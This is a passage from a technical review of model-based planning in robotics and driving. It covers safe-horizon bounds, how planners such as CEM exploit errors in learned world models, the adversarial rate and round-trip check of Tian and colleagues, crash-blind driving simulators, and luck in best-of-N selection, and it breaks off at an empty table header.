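If the largest reward available in one step, g, is 1, the safe horizon is 11 for δ = 0.01 and 101 for δ = 0.0001. The paper's simpler and slightly stricter rule, √(g/δ), gives 10 and 100. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the guaranteed safe horizon only about tenfold.

The guarantee doesn't cap the planner's loss at g. The wrong policy may score slightly higher in the simulator, which doesn't count as g-exploitation, and still be worse in the real world by almost 2g.

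However, the horizon limit is often too cautious. It can't be tightened for all cases, because the paper constructs one that reaches it exactly. In that case, one action is safe, another carries a small risk of ending all future reward, and the simulator swaps the two. In two three-state examples found by computer search, with an effective horizon of 10, the limits on reversals were 8.79 and 8.52, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. In another example, the limit was 5.58, but the simulator ranked all the policies correctly.

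Using the formula for a robot is harder still. δ is set by the simulator's worst state and action, even if the robot never encounters them. The theorem also covers only finite sets of states. Total variation distance does not distinguish near misses from large ones, so if a cup always ends up in one exact place and the simulator always predicts a place a millimetre away, δ is 1. The formula then guarantees a horizon of only 1 + g, even though the prediction may be accurate enough for the robot to pick up the cup.

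### When the rollout stops short of the goal

Alrasheed and colleagues measured how much short rollouts hurt performance. They trained latent world models to control a simulated robot arm in sixteen manipulation tasks, which take an expert between 16 and 53 control steps. The planner used three rounds of CEM with 100 candidates each to search for plans whose imagined states came close to an image of the finished task. In one condition, it received only the first camera image and then continued from its own predictions. It succeeded in 23% of episodes with five-step rollouts and in 36% with thirty-step rollouts. Out of 320 paired episodes, the longer rollouts turned 58 failures into successes and 15 successes into failures. However, they reduced success at closing a door from 85% to 35%.

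Thirty-step rollouts needed six times as much computation as five-step rollouts. To test whether this explained the gain, the researchers compared 100 five-step candidates with 17 thirty-step candidates in a second condition, where the planner saw the real result after each step. These took 500 and 510 simulated steps per round, so the NH formula would give almost the same chance of a false jump. Success was 30% with the five-step candidates and 47% with the thirty-step candidates. Using 100 thirty-step candidates raised it only slightly further, to 52%.

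The clearest evidence comes from replacing the learned model with the physics simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. The planner kept its five-step rollouts, saw the real result after each step, and aimed for states from an expert's demonstration. Switching to the simulator raised the success rate from 76% to 92% when the target was five steps ahead, but only from 40% to 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The comparison is not exact because the simulator used true distances and the learned model used distances between latent states.

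A five-step rollout fails on distant targets because it ends before the outcomes of good and bad plans differ much. The best of a batch of random plans came 40% closer to the target than the average plan when the target was five steps ahead, but only 7% closer when it was twenty steps ahead. Distance can also be misleading, since a gripper may have to move away from its final position before it can grasp the object. In one test with the target twenty steps ahead, the expert's next five steps towards closing a drawer scored worse than 75% of random alternatives. With twenty-step rollouts, the expert's actions beat every random alternative.

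Alrasheed and colleagues tried to overcome the problem with better predictors. A predictor 81 times larger was more accurate but did not extend the distance at which five-step rollouts ranked actions reliably. Training the model on sequences of five of its own predictions, instead of one, extended that distance from five steps to ten, but training on sequences of twenty extended it no further.

### Why sixteen candidates were enough

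The same paper also tested different values of N with candidates from a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns images and an instruction into motor commands. The policy proposed several action sequences, and the world model chose the one that came closest to a target five steps ahead. With eight proposals, success across the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, the researchers tried 1, 8, 16 and 32 proposals, and success peaked at 16.

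This plateau may have a cause other than the optimizer's curse. A policy that keeps proposing similar actions will eventually run out of better ones, and even a perfect scorer would then gain little from more proposals. On these seven tasks, with eight proposals, the learned model achieved 82% of the improvement that the physics simulator achieved, so scoring errors took away little of the improvement at that N. Testing both scorers with 32 proposals would help distinguish the two explanations. With only four values of N tested, the true peak could also lie anywhere between 8 and 32.

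Adding candidates did not make up for an uninformative score either. When the researchers gave the CEM planner ten times as many candidates on three tasks it had failed, it still failed all 60 episodes.

### Choosing a rollout length with both costs in mind

The safe-horizon theorem supports short horizons, while these experiments support longer ones. Both results can hold because the theorem compares the simulator with the world at the same horizon, which leaves out what the planner loses by ignoring everything beyond it. For example, a one-step planner may be almost impossible to exploit but still never open a door if it first has to move away from the handle.

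The runs without feedback are also weaker evidence about compounding errors than the figures of five and thirty suggest. The two planners differed in how far ahead they looked for each decision, but both kept planning from their own predictions for up to 100 control steps, so errors could build up over the whole episode in either case.

Simulator errors still reduced the benefit of looking further ahead. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, lengthening the rollout from five steps to twenty raised success from 3.8% to 55% with the physics simulator, but only from 17% to 37% with the learned model. Part of this difference may come from the different distance measures.

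In the ranking tests, twenty-step rollouts always scored the expert's actions above random alternatives. But when the researchers made the alternatives by slightly changing the expert's own actions, up to 25% of them scored better than the expert. A search that works well produces many close alternatives like these, so a simulator that ranks random plans perfectly over a given rollout length may still misrank the plans that CEM compares.

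The rollout should therefore at least reach the point where good and bad candidates differ. Each step beyond that adds simulator error and computation but little information about which candidate is better. If the goal is too far away for the simulator to predict accurately, a nearer target can help more than a longer rollout. With feedback, five-step rollouts aimed at targets five steps ahead succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 52% for thirty-step rollouts aimed at the finished task. However, those nearer targets came from an expert's demonstration of the same episode, and Alrasheed and colleagues leave open how a planner could find them by itself.

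## What happens when planners search harder in learned world models

A planner can search harder by scoring more candidates in each round or by running more rounds. The best predicted score usually keeps improving either way, so researchers can't use it to tell when the extra search stops helping. To find out, they have to execute plans produced with different amounts of search.

### Two early studies

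In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) compared planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone adjusts an image until a classifier mislabels it. A planner likewise adjusts actions until the simulator predicts success. They argued that a more efficient search is more likely to find a plan that succeeds only in the simulator. They tested CEM against gradient search, which calculates how a small change to each action would change the predicted return, then adjusts all the actions at once.

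In one test, a gradient search had to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor from 100 to 130 kmol per hour by moving three valves. It found abrupt valve movements that were acceptable in the learned model but broke the reactor's pressure limit when executed. On two movement tasks, whether gradient search and a second search method exploited the model's errors depended on the number of motor commands. Neither did when balancing a pole on a cart, which takes few commands, but both did when controlling a running robot called Half-cheetah, which takes more. Gradient search did so much more strongly.

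As a remedy, Boney and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from recorded states and actions. If this network makes large corrections to a plan, the plan is unlike the recordings, and the planner lowers its score. With this penalty, CEM's average return on Half-cheetah rose from 10,955 to 12,967. Gradient search went from failing completely to a return of 12,796. The returns had standard deviations of about 3,000, so the improvement in gradient search is clearer than the gain for CEM.

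*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared learned simulators with the exact physics simulator on five tasks. The CEM-based planner ran a single round of 200 to 500 candidates per decision. The predicted reward often exceeded the reward obtained when the planner used a learned simulator, but rarely did when it used exact physics. This happened most of all for a humanoid, where the planner found actions that made the simulated body float in mid-air.

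In another task, catching a ball in a cup, the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The learned simulator predicted collisions between ball and cup for ordinary action sequences, but the search found sequences for which it predicted none. On every task except the humanoid, the planner still earned only slightly less reward than it did with exact physics.

### Executing the plan after every round

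Tian and colleagues measured how often a search finds a working plan and then replaces it with a failing one, which neither of the studies above did. They used three latent world models released by other groups: DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. Their main tests used DINO-WM on the Wall task and LeWM on the Cube and TwoRoom tasks. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to a target.

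CEM ran its usual 30 rounds of 300 candidates, and each plan had five blocks of five actions. After every round, the researchers executed CEM's current mean plan from the starting state. They compared the cost the simulator predicted for the plan with the cost of the state the plan actually reached.

| Task | Problems | Success at the best round | After 30 rounds | After 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
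| Wall | 148 | 56% | 39% | 28% |
| Cube | 200 | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| TwoRoom | 200 | 80% | 77% | 75% |

On Wall, success peaked after 11 rounds. On all three tasks, the predicted cost kept falling, by a factor of 30 to 200 over the search, while the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose.

Extra rounds did more harm than extra candidates. On Wall, success was 39% with 300 candidates per round and 30 rounds. Doubling the rounds to 60 lowered it to 28%. Tripling the candidates to 900 instead gave 45%, even though that search scored 27,000 rollouts and the 60-round search scored only 18,000. The total number of rollouts is therefore a poor measure of the risk in CEM. More candidates per round didn't reliably help, since the increase on Wall was not statistically significant and success on Cube was 59% with 900 candidates, compared with 64% with 300.

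### The adversarial rate

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the simulator predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when executed. Their measure for a whole planner, the adversarial rate, counts the problems that the planner solves in at least one round and divides that number into those that its final plan fails:

adversarial rate = problems solved in some round but failed by the final plan / problems solved in some round

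On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122 (52%). Choosing the right round for each problem would have solved 82% of all problems, compared with 39% for the final plan. No planner can make that choice without executing the plans, but the gap shows that CEM often found a solution and discarded it.

They tested thirteen combinations of simulator, task and search method, each with its usual amount of search:

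| Task | Planner | Solved problems that the final plan failed | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
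| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Tian and colleagues regard the seven planners with rates of 14% or more as needing repair and the other six as sound. The same simulator can fall into either group depending on the task. DINO-WM lost about half of its solved problems with CEM on Wall, but none on PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, or PointMaze. But with only 50 solved problems, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

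A failure after an earlier success could also mean that the search had moved away from the successful plan by chance. Tian and colleagues checked this by comparing the two plans' predicted costs. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost on all 61 Wall problems and all 21 Cube problems that allowed the comparison, so CEM had found a plan that scored better in the simulator but did worse in the environment.

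The adversarial rate leaves out problems that the planner never solves, so a low rate doesn't imply high success. When the researchers limited each action on TwoRoom to the range in the training data, the adversarial rate fell from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 77% to 70%.

### Why the predictions don't reveal the failures

A planner could try to detect a bad plan by checking whether its predicted future looks strange. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round, where the current plan either still worked or had started to fail. They measured the probability that a warning score is higher for a randomly chosen failing plan than for a randomly chosen working one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

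| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores depend only on the predicted states, and the search has already selected plans whose predicted states look like the goal. A goal image shows an ordinary scene, so a predicted end state that resembles it also resembles the training data. On Cube, 95% of the failing plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real images are, and on Wall, all but one of the failing plans did.

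The actions are slightly more informative, because some failing plans on Wall contain unusually large ones. On Cube, only 3% of actions fall outside the training range, and the failing plans mostly combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the simulator mispredicts.

### How the signal fades between rounds

Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from single rounds on Wall to see how much of the difference in predicted cost was real. On average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20.

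In the normal model, this share is t²/(t² + s²), where t is the spread of the true values and s is the spread of the errors. The ratio s/t was therefore 0.42 at round 10 and 1.13 at round 20, so the errors became almost three times as large relative to the true differences between candidates. One likely reason is that CEM's candidates become more alike as the search narrows, so their true costs differ less, while their errors may not shrink as quickly.

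The normal model doesn't fully explain the decline. With a share of 44%, choosing candidates with a lower predicted cost should still lower the true cost, only more slowly, but the true cost on Wall rose. The share may have been negative on some problems even though its average was positive, or the scores may be less reliable among the elites than among all candidates.

### Wrong labels in the training data

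Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts that an action changes the agent's position by half the true amount. The failing plans exploit this error with actions that are too large.

Training the released model further on corrected positions lowered CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised its success from 39% to 82%. The extra training alone can't explain this improvement, because in a comparison on 50 problems, the same training gave 42% success with the original labels and 84% with the corrected ones.

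The largest decline in the study, a loss of half the solved problems, came from an unusually simple and systematic error, so other learned simulators may not decline as much. But the error had gone unnoticed because the validation loss, which measures error on held-out data, was normal. If the held-out data contain the same wrong positions, a model that reproduces them has a low validation loss.

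Repairing another simulator had the opposite outcome. The released LeWM model for TwoRoom contains layers that rescale signals using averages stored during training. Recalculating these averages lowered the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%, and its success rate barely changed, from 77% to 76%. The rise is only about five problems, so it is weak evidence that greater accuracy made the planner worse. But the result does show that average error can fall fivefold without reducing the errors that the search finds.

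Lutter and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch. When they trained simulators on longer sequences of the simulators' own predictions, the prediction error kept falling, but the planner's reward eventually dropped on two tasks. In the cup task, the planner earned a high reward only with a simulator that used coarse time steps, although that simulator's error was about ten times that of simulators with finer steps. The planner needs a simulator that never lets the ball through the bottom of the cup, but the simulator doesn't have to predict the ball's exact path after it hits the cup.

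### The round-trip check

The predicted states in failing plans on Wall look normal, but the planned actions don't match them. To fix the planner, Tian and colleagues trained a small network on real pairs of consecutive states to infer the action that led from one to the other. During planning, this network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes candidates whose planned actions differ from the inferred ones.

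The network can recover only the sum of the five actions in a block. Moving right by 2 units five times leads to the same place as moving right by 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0, so the states before and after the block don't determine the individual actions. On TwoRoom, a network that predicted the sum explained 96% of the sum's variation, while one that predicted the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average.

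Suppose a block moves the agent right by a total of 10 units, but the predicted states show the movement that normally follows from a total of 5. The network reads back 5, and the squared mismatch is 25. The average of these squared mismatches over the five blocks is the residual r, and each candidate's cost becomes

ĉ + β × (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) × r

Here ĉ is the predicted cost, and σ is the standard deviation across the candidates in the round. With β = 1, the penalty varies as much between candidates as the predicted cost does. When the simulator predicts a lower cost for a failing plan than for a working one, the check corrects the choice if the failing plan's penalty is higher by more than that cost difference. The network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and increased planning time by 0.2% and 3.1%, respectively.

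Success after a single search compares with other remedies as follows:

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Actions limited to the training range | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Stopping at a round chosen on separate problems | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Reading back individual actions | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

On Wall, the check reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 10% without using corrected labels. At round 20, 80% of a predicted difference carried over to the true costs with the check, compared with 44% without it. Stopping early avoids the harmful rounds but gives up the improvements that later rounds can bring once the errors are reduced.

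Tian and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five predictors on Wall, penalizing plans on which the predictors disagreed, and reached 61% success. Predictors trained on the same wrong labels can agree on the same wrong position, in which case the penalty doesn't catch the error. When the agent could replan, the check raised success from 70% to 81% on Cube but only from 88% to 89% on Wall, where each search stopped after 10 rounds.

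The gains varied across the other planners that needed repair. Success with MPPI and JEPA-WM on Wall rose from 56% to 94%. On Reacher, where the actions are torques on a robot's joints, it rose only from 37% to 41%. The effects of torques don't simply add up within a block, so their sum is less useful for predicting where the arm will be.

More search can still make the repaired planner worse. With 60 rounds instead of 30, its success rate on Wall fell from 76% to 65%, although it stayed roughly level on the other two tasks. The check also compares a plan only with the simulator's prediction for that plan, so it can miss errors in that prediction. For example, the simulator might predict that a cube rises when the arm lifts, when the cube would really slip from the gripper. The predicted states would still match the lifting action, so the penalty may be small.

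None of the six sound planners gained significantly from the check, and some did worse with it. Success with JEPA-WM on PushT fell from 67% to 52%, and with DINO-WM on PointMaze from 100% to 92%. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring a planner's adversarial rate on about 50 separate problems, and not using the check if the rate is low.

### Small searches around a trained policy

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) searches far less than the MPPI planner it replaces. A trained policy proposes five candidate action sequences, the planner improves each with one gradient step, and the robot executes the first action of the best one. With three-step rollouts, this takes 15 simulated steps per decision, compared with 9,216 for MPPI.

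Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where a motor has to swing a two-part pendulum upright, and found only small differences. They suggest that the rollouts were short enough for accurate prediction and that replanning at every step compensated for errors. They compared returns on only one task and didn't measure how the gap between predicted and actual returns changes as the search grows. The version they tested used 15-step rollouts in a different simulator. In a separate performance test, more gradient steps or longer rollouts made results worse in some environments.

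Their planner depends heavily on the policy's proposals. When they replaced these with 512 random candidates and used five gradient steps, the return on Humanoid Run fell from 531 to 7. The policy scored 458 without planning. Random commands for a humanoid may contain almost no good plans, so the drop doesn't prove that the larger search exploited the simulator.

### The same simulator, different candidates

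In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated the quality of the candidates from the quality of the simulator. They used a fixed simulator for AntMaze, a task in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. The simulator's original planner, H-JEPA, improves random starting plans with up to 90 gradient steps.

At 720 saved moments, researchers executed the planner's choice after different numbers of search steps. The actual distance from the target, measured in the simulator's latent space, fell on average from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and the gap between the predicted and actual distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

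Then they took eight candidates from each of three sources, executed them all from the same state, and repeated this at 300 moments. Picking at random would find the best of eight 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the candidates | Rank correlation with true results | Simulator picks the best | True error of its pick | Average overstatement, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of eight gradient searches | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
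| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposals trained to reach the goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The simulator could rank recorded actions but not the winners of long searches. Each winner was already the highest-scoring of 100 plans optimized against the simulator, so the remaining differences in predicted score did not help predict the true results. Accuracy measured on recorded actions would therefore have greatly overstated the simulator's usefulness at the end of the search. The recorded actions still gave the worst outcomes because nobody had chosen them for the current goal.

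Liu and colleagues built a planner around the third source, a network that proposes plans similar to recorded ones but aimed at the current goal. The robot solved 44.7% of AntMaze episodes when it executed a single proposal at each planning level. Choosing among 8 to 16 proposals per level raised this to 68.7%, and choosing among 100 to 200 raised it to 78.7%. In the original planner, the success rate was 72.0% with 100 random starting plans at the lowest level and 70.0% with 500.

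A few gradient steps also helped when a penalty kept each plan close to its original proposal. Success was 84.0% without gradient steps, 94.7% with two, 91.3% with ten and 90.7% with twenty. The drop from two steps to twenty was six of 150 episodes and may be due to chance, but the extra steps did not help.

### More candidates from a fixed set

In *Relational Learning as World Modeling*, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tested one-shot selection on TabWM, a database simulator. TabWM takes examples of earlier actions and their effects, then predicts which records a new action will change. For example, expediting one order might use up the remaining stock and delay another.

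At each of 160 decisions in 40 artificial systems, they drew 64 legal sequences of three actions and let the planner choose among the first 1, 4, 16 or all 64. They scored the candidates once with TabWM and once with the true simulator. TabWM's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with the true returns. The median true returns of the chosen sequences were:

| N | Chosen with TabWM | Chosen with the true simulator | Difference |
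|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.019 | −1.019 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.462 | −0.348 | 0.114 |
| 16 | −0.323 | −0.078 | 0.245 |
| 64 | −0.165 | 0.285 | 0.450 |

Each increase in the number of candidates improved the result, and going from 16 to 64 helped in 30 of the 40 systems. Some of the gain came from avoiding heavily penalized actions, which a planner can do without predicting their effects. With 64 candidates, a planner that assumed actions changed nothing reached −0.398, while planning with TabWM reached −0.165, so TabWM's predictions accounted for the difference.

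The candidates in this test came from a fixed set of legal actions, and the planner never generated new ones around those that TabWM overrated. Even so, TabWM's errors lost a larger share of the possible gain as N grew. Choosing with TabWM achieved 83% of the true simulator's gain over a single random sequence at N = 4, but only 65% at N = 64. In the normal model, this share would stay constant. The figures are medians, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that TabWM ranked the leading candidates less reliably than the rest.

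## Selection with video generators and language models as simulators

The driving simulator in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) takes about 23 seconds on one graphics processor to generate a 25-frame clip, so scoring 100 candidates one after another would take over 38 minutes. Planners that use video generators are therefore limited to a small N, which limits the effect of normally distributed errors. The largest of N such errors averages 0.56 standard deviations at N = 2 and 1.77 at N = 16. But a small N gives little protection if the simulator makes the same mistake about every dangerous candidate.

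### Simulators that leave out the crash

Survivorship bias is the error of learning only from cases that turned out well. The recordings that developers use to train driving simulators contain almost no collisions, because crashes are rare and the drivers usually brake or steer away in time. The training data includes many dangerous situations, but nearly all of them end safely.

The researchers tested this on 100 dashcam recordings in which the camera car crashed. Each simulator received a single frame and the path the car took, then generated the next 25 frames. People who didn't know which simulator had produced a clip judged whether it showed a collision. When the prediction started half a second before impact, the existing simulators Vista and GEM showed a collision in 9% and 12% of scenes, respectively. Both did even worse when it started earlier. Little about the future is uncertain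 half a second before a crash, so uncertainty can't be the main reason for the misses.

Most often, the generated car left the path the researchers had specified, for example by slowing down or stopping. In other clips, the scene froze or the other vehicle moved in step with the car, so the gap between them never closed. These two patterns account for nearly two thirds of all scenes with either simulator. In the rest of the collision-free clips, the other road user changed course or speed, or disappeared. In one Vista clip, a van crossing the road vanishes, which prevents a side collision.

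When the car in a generated video leaves its specified path, the planner scores the wrong action. For example, if the planner requests a video of the car driving on but the video shows it braking, the planner assigns the score for that safe result to driving on.

These errors don't average out across candidates, because the simulator overrates the most dangerous ones most. Generating several clips per candidate may not help either. The test used one clip per scene, so Vista's 9% could mean that every scene has a 9% chance of showing the collision, or that 9% of scenes always show it and the rest never do. Generating ten clips per scene would raise the share of scenes with at least one collision clip to 61% in the first case but leave it at 9% in the second.

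To correct the bias, the researchers trained a new simulator on 6,194 crash clips as well as ordinary driving, and gave extra weight in training to the parts of the image that contain other road users. This simulator showed a collision in 86% of the crash scenes. It also showed a collision in 8% of 50 dashcam clips where none occurred, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. The crash scenes came from the same collection as the training clips, so 86% may be too optimistic for other footage. The researchers didn't train a version without crash clips, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from the new data.

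### Choosing between two trajectories

The planner in this study gives each generated clip the score

R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C)/12

T measures how long the car keeps a safe distance, P its progress and C its comfort. S is 1 if the car never comes within half a metre of another road user and at most 0.5 if it does. All four are between 0 and 1.

If the simulator misses a collision, the score can rise both because S stays at 1 and because P can reward different behaviour. If the simulator predicts danger when the car continues as before, P rewards slowing down. Otherwise, P rewards moving forward, so the planner favours the trajectory that drives towards the hazard.

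The researchers collected 200 scenes in which two driving policies proposed different trajectories, one scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2 on the official evaluator of the NAVSIM driving benchmark. Selecting trajectories with Vista gave an average score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the new simulator and 0.959 for always choosing the better trajectory. These averages imply that selection with Vista found the better trajectory in roughly 58–66% of scenes and selection with the new simulator in 77–82%, compared with 50% for random choice.

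They then recorded a research van approaching a pedestrian dummy that someone pulled across its path. A person drove the van, and the simulators only judged saved frames afterwards. The right choice was to continue before the dummy started to cross and to brake after it started.

| Moment | Frames | Right choices with Vista | Right choices with the new simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 30 | 30 | 27 |
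| During the crossing | 30 | 9 | 30 |

A test that used only ordinary driving would have favoured Vista. The new simulator's three errors were all cases of braking too early. In one frame from the crossing, the new simulator gave driving on a score of 0.06 and braking a score of 0.98, while Vista gave them 0.75 and 0.59. In Vista's clips, the dummy could stay at the same distance from the van while the van kept moving.

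Both tests compared two trajectories at a time, so they don't measure the effect of N. The earlier arithmetic for false scores gives a rough estimate. Suppose k candidates would crash, and one of them wins if the simulator misses any of their collisions. If the simulator detects each collision independently with probability r, a dangerous candidate wins with probability 1 − r^k. For r = 0.86, this is 14% with one such candidate, 53% with five and 78% with ten. The risk would grow more slowly with k if the simulator tended to miss all the collisions in a scene together.

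### Sixteen samples and ten points of success

In Yuan and colleagues' simulated kitchen, choosing among 16 candidates whose outcomes were known raised the success rate from 68.9% to 79.2%. Sampling therefore seemed able to add about ten percentage points for any planner that could identify the right candidate.

None of the tested scores recovered this gain. Selecting by a vision-language model's judgment of whether the predicted image showed progress on the task reached 66.7%, the same as selecting by the robot model's own value estimate. Selecting by similarity between the predicted and current images reached 68.8%. At the six moments with both successful and failed candidates, 18% of the candidates succeeded, so random picks would have succeeded about once. Image similarity picked one success and the other two scores picked none, but the test is too small to show that any of the three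 does worse than chance.

Yuan and colleagues also used each of 17 scores to choose the robot's actions on 24 tasks, with four candidates per decision. Success ranged from 64.3% to 66.8%, compared with 65.9% when the robot executed a single sample. The learned value estimate did best, and a score for physical plausibility did worst. However, the robot model predicts only one future moment, so the physical plausibility score could not be applied to a sequence of movements. Two of the scores from vision-language models rated all four candidates equally at 60% and 79% of decisions, and the planner then took the first candidate.

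A third test covered 64 moments from all phases of the tasks, and the robot executed each plan in full before planning again. With 16 candidates, random choice succeeded 50.2% of the time and the best choice 59.4%, while choosing by any of the three scores succeeded between 50.0% and 51.6% of the time.

### Luck after the choice

Each candidate covers only a short part of the task. The policy then samples new actions for the rest, which may succeed or fail by chance. Yuan and colleagues ran each candidate only once, so the candidate with the best outcome may just have had the luckiest continuation. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) point this out in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* and identify it as the optimizer's curse.

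Suppose all candidates are equally good and each has a 10% chance of success. At least one candidate then succeeds 34% of the time with 4 candidates and 81% of the time with 16. Picking the candidate that happened to succeed appears to gain 24 percentage points with 4 candidates and 71 with 16, but a planner choosing in advance could gain nothing. At most moments in the kitchen, success was nearly certain or nearly impossible, so the average apparent gain was much smaller.

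To separate real differences from luck, Gao and colleagues saved the exact state of the physics simulator, executed each candidate from that state and continued each one several times. Let Y(c, j) be 1 if candidate c succeeds in continuation j and 0 if it fails. They compared two averages over the continuations:

- apparent gain: max over c of Y(c, j) − mean over c of Y(c, j)
- held-out gain: Y(c*, j) − mean over c of Y(c, j), where c* is the candidate with the most successes in the other continuations

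They call the second method a held-out oracle, because it selects on some continuations and scores the choice on another.

Suppose three candidates each have three continuations. If A always succeeds while B and C always fail, the apparent and held-out gains are both 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If instead A succeeds only in the first continuation, B only in the second and C only in the third, the apparent gain is still 0.67, because every continuation contains one success. The held-out gain is −0.33, because the candidates that look best in any two continuations fail in the third. When candidates are equally good and their outcomes are independent, the held-out gain averages zero over many decisions.

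Gao and colleagues repeated the kitchen test on three tasks. With one continuation per candidate, they found an apparent gain of 12.3 points, close to the original result. With four new continuations and N = 16, the apparent gain was 10.2 points and the held-out gain was 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 2.3. As N grew, the apparent gain rose because each candidate added another chance of a lucky continuation. The held-out gain stayed flat because the candidates were nearly the same. After execution, their gripper positions typically differed by only 1.5 to 3.5 millimetres.

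All candidates used the same random seeds in a given continuation, but tiny differences between the candidates still changed what happened later. When the researchers changed the seeds, 98% of the variation in outcomes between candidates changed too.

This noise was in the continuations, not in the learned simulator. The result shows that any score would have missed most of the gain from the best possible choice, against which Yuan and colleagues had measured the scores. It doesn't show that the video model made false predictions, because both gains come from executed actions and neither uses a predicted image.

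### Bounding the real gain

The held-out gain can also be too low, because three outcomes per candidate are not enough to identify the best one reliably. In a normal model, selecting on k continuations achieves a fraction 1/√(1 + λ/k) of the real gain, where λ is the variance due to luck divided by the variance of the candidates' true success rates. For the robot model Cosmos Policy on a second set of tasks, Gao and colleagues estimated λ at 10.5. Selecting on three continuations would then achieve 47% of the real gain, and selecting on sixteen would achieve 78%.

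They therefore ran 17 continuations per candidate with three robot models on that second set. The held-out gain is a lower bound on average, because the chosen candidate can't be better than the best one. Selecting and scoring on all 17 continuations together gives an upper bound on average, since the winner's success rate is too high for the reason that Smith and Winkler proved. In percentage points, the estimates were:

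| Robot model | Apparent gain | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 7.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Flex-π | 4.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 6.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

The real gain was therefore probably not zero. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that the upper bound for Cosmos Policy would be clearly below half the apparent gain, but it was 52%.

### Making the candidates differ

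Yuan and colleagues had tried to increase variety by picking the most dissimilar actions out of 32 samples, but the best achievable success was no higher than with the first samples drawn. Gao and colleagues instead shifted the policy's own plan by about 2, 5 or 10 centimetres in each of six directions, which gave seven candidates at each distance.

Between 67% and 95% of the apparent gain from these candidates remained in the held-out test. The best candidate beat the policy's own plan by 4.5 to 16 points, depending on the robot model and task. But plans with the largest shift were on average 7 to 14 points worse than the original in the kitchen, so shifting plans without a good way to choose among them will do harm. Almost all the gain came from situations where the original plan tended to fail.

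The predicted futures contained some information about which shifted plan would succeed. Gao and colleagues trained a linear formula to rank candidates from the video model's internal representation of the future. Across eleven conditions in the kitchen, its rank correlation with the true outcomes averaged 0.19. The same kind of formula reached 0.15 when it used the real future, so the prediction had lost no detectable information. A correlation of 0.19 is still weak, and in the normal model, selecting with it gives about a fifth of the gain that perfect scores would.

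The model's own value estimate had a correlation of only 0.01, although it was good at telling promising situations from hopeless ones. It had mostly learned differences between situations, which are much larger than differences between plans in the same situation. The estimate was also noisy. When the researchers scored the same candidates twice with different random seeds, the same candidate won both times in only 15–27% of cases, compared with 17% expected by chance.

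The researchers used these findings to build a two-part selector. The first part predicts whether the policy's own plan will fail. If failure seems unlikely, the robot executes that plan unchanged. Otherwise, the video model predicts the results of twelve shifted versions of the plan, and the second part chooses among them. The researchers trained both parts on plans they had executed in the physics simulator.

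| Test | Policy alone | With the selector |
|---|---|---|
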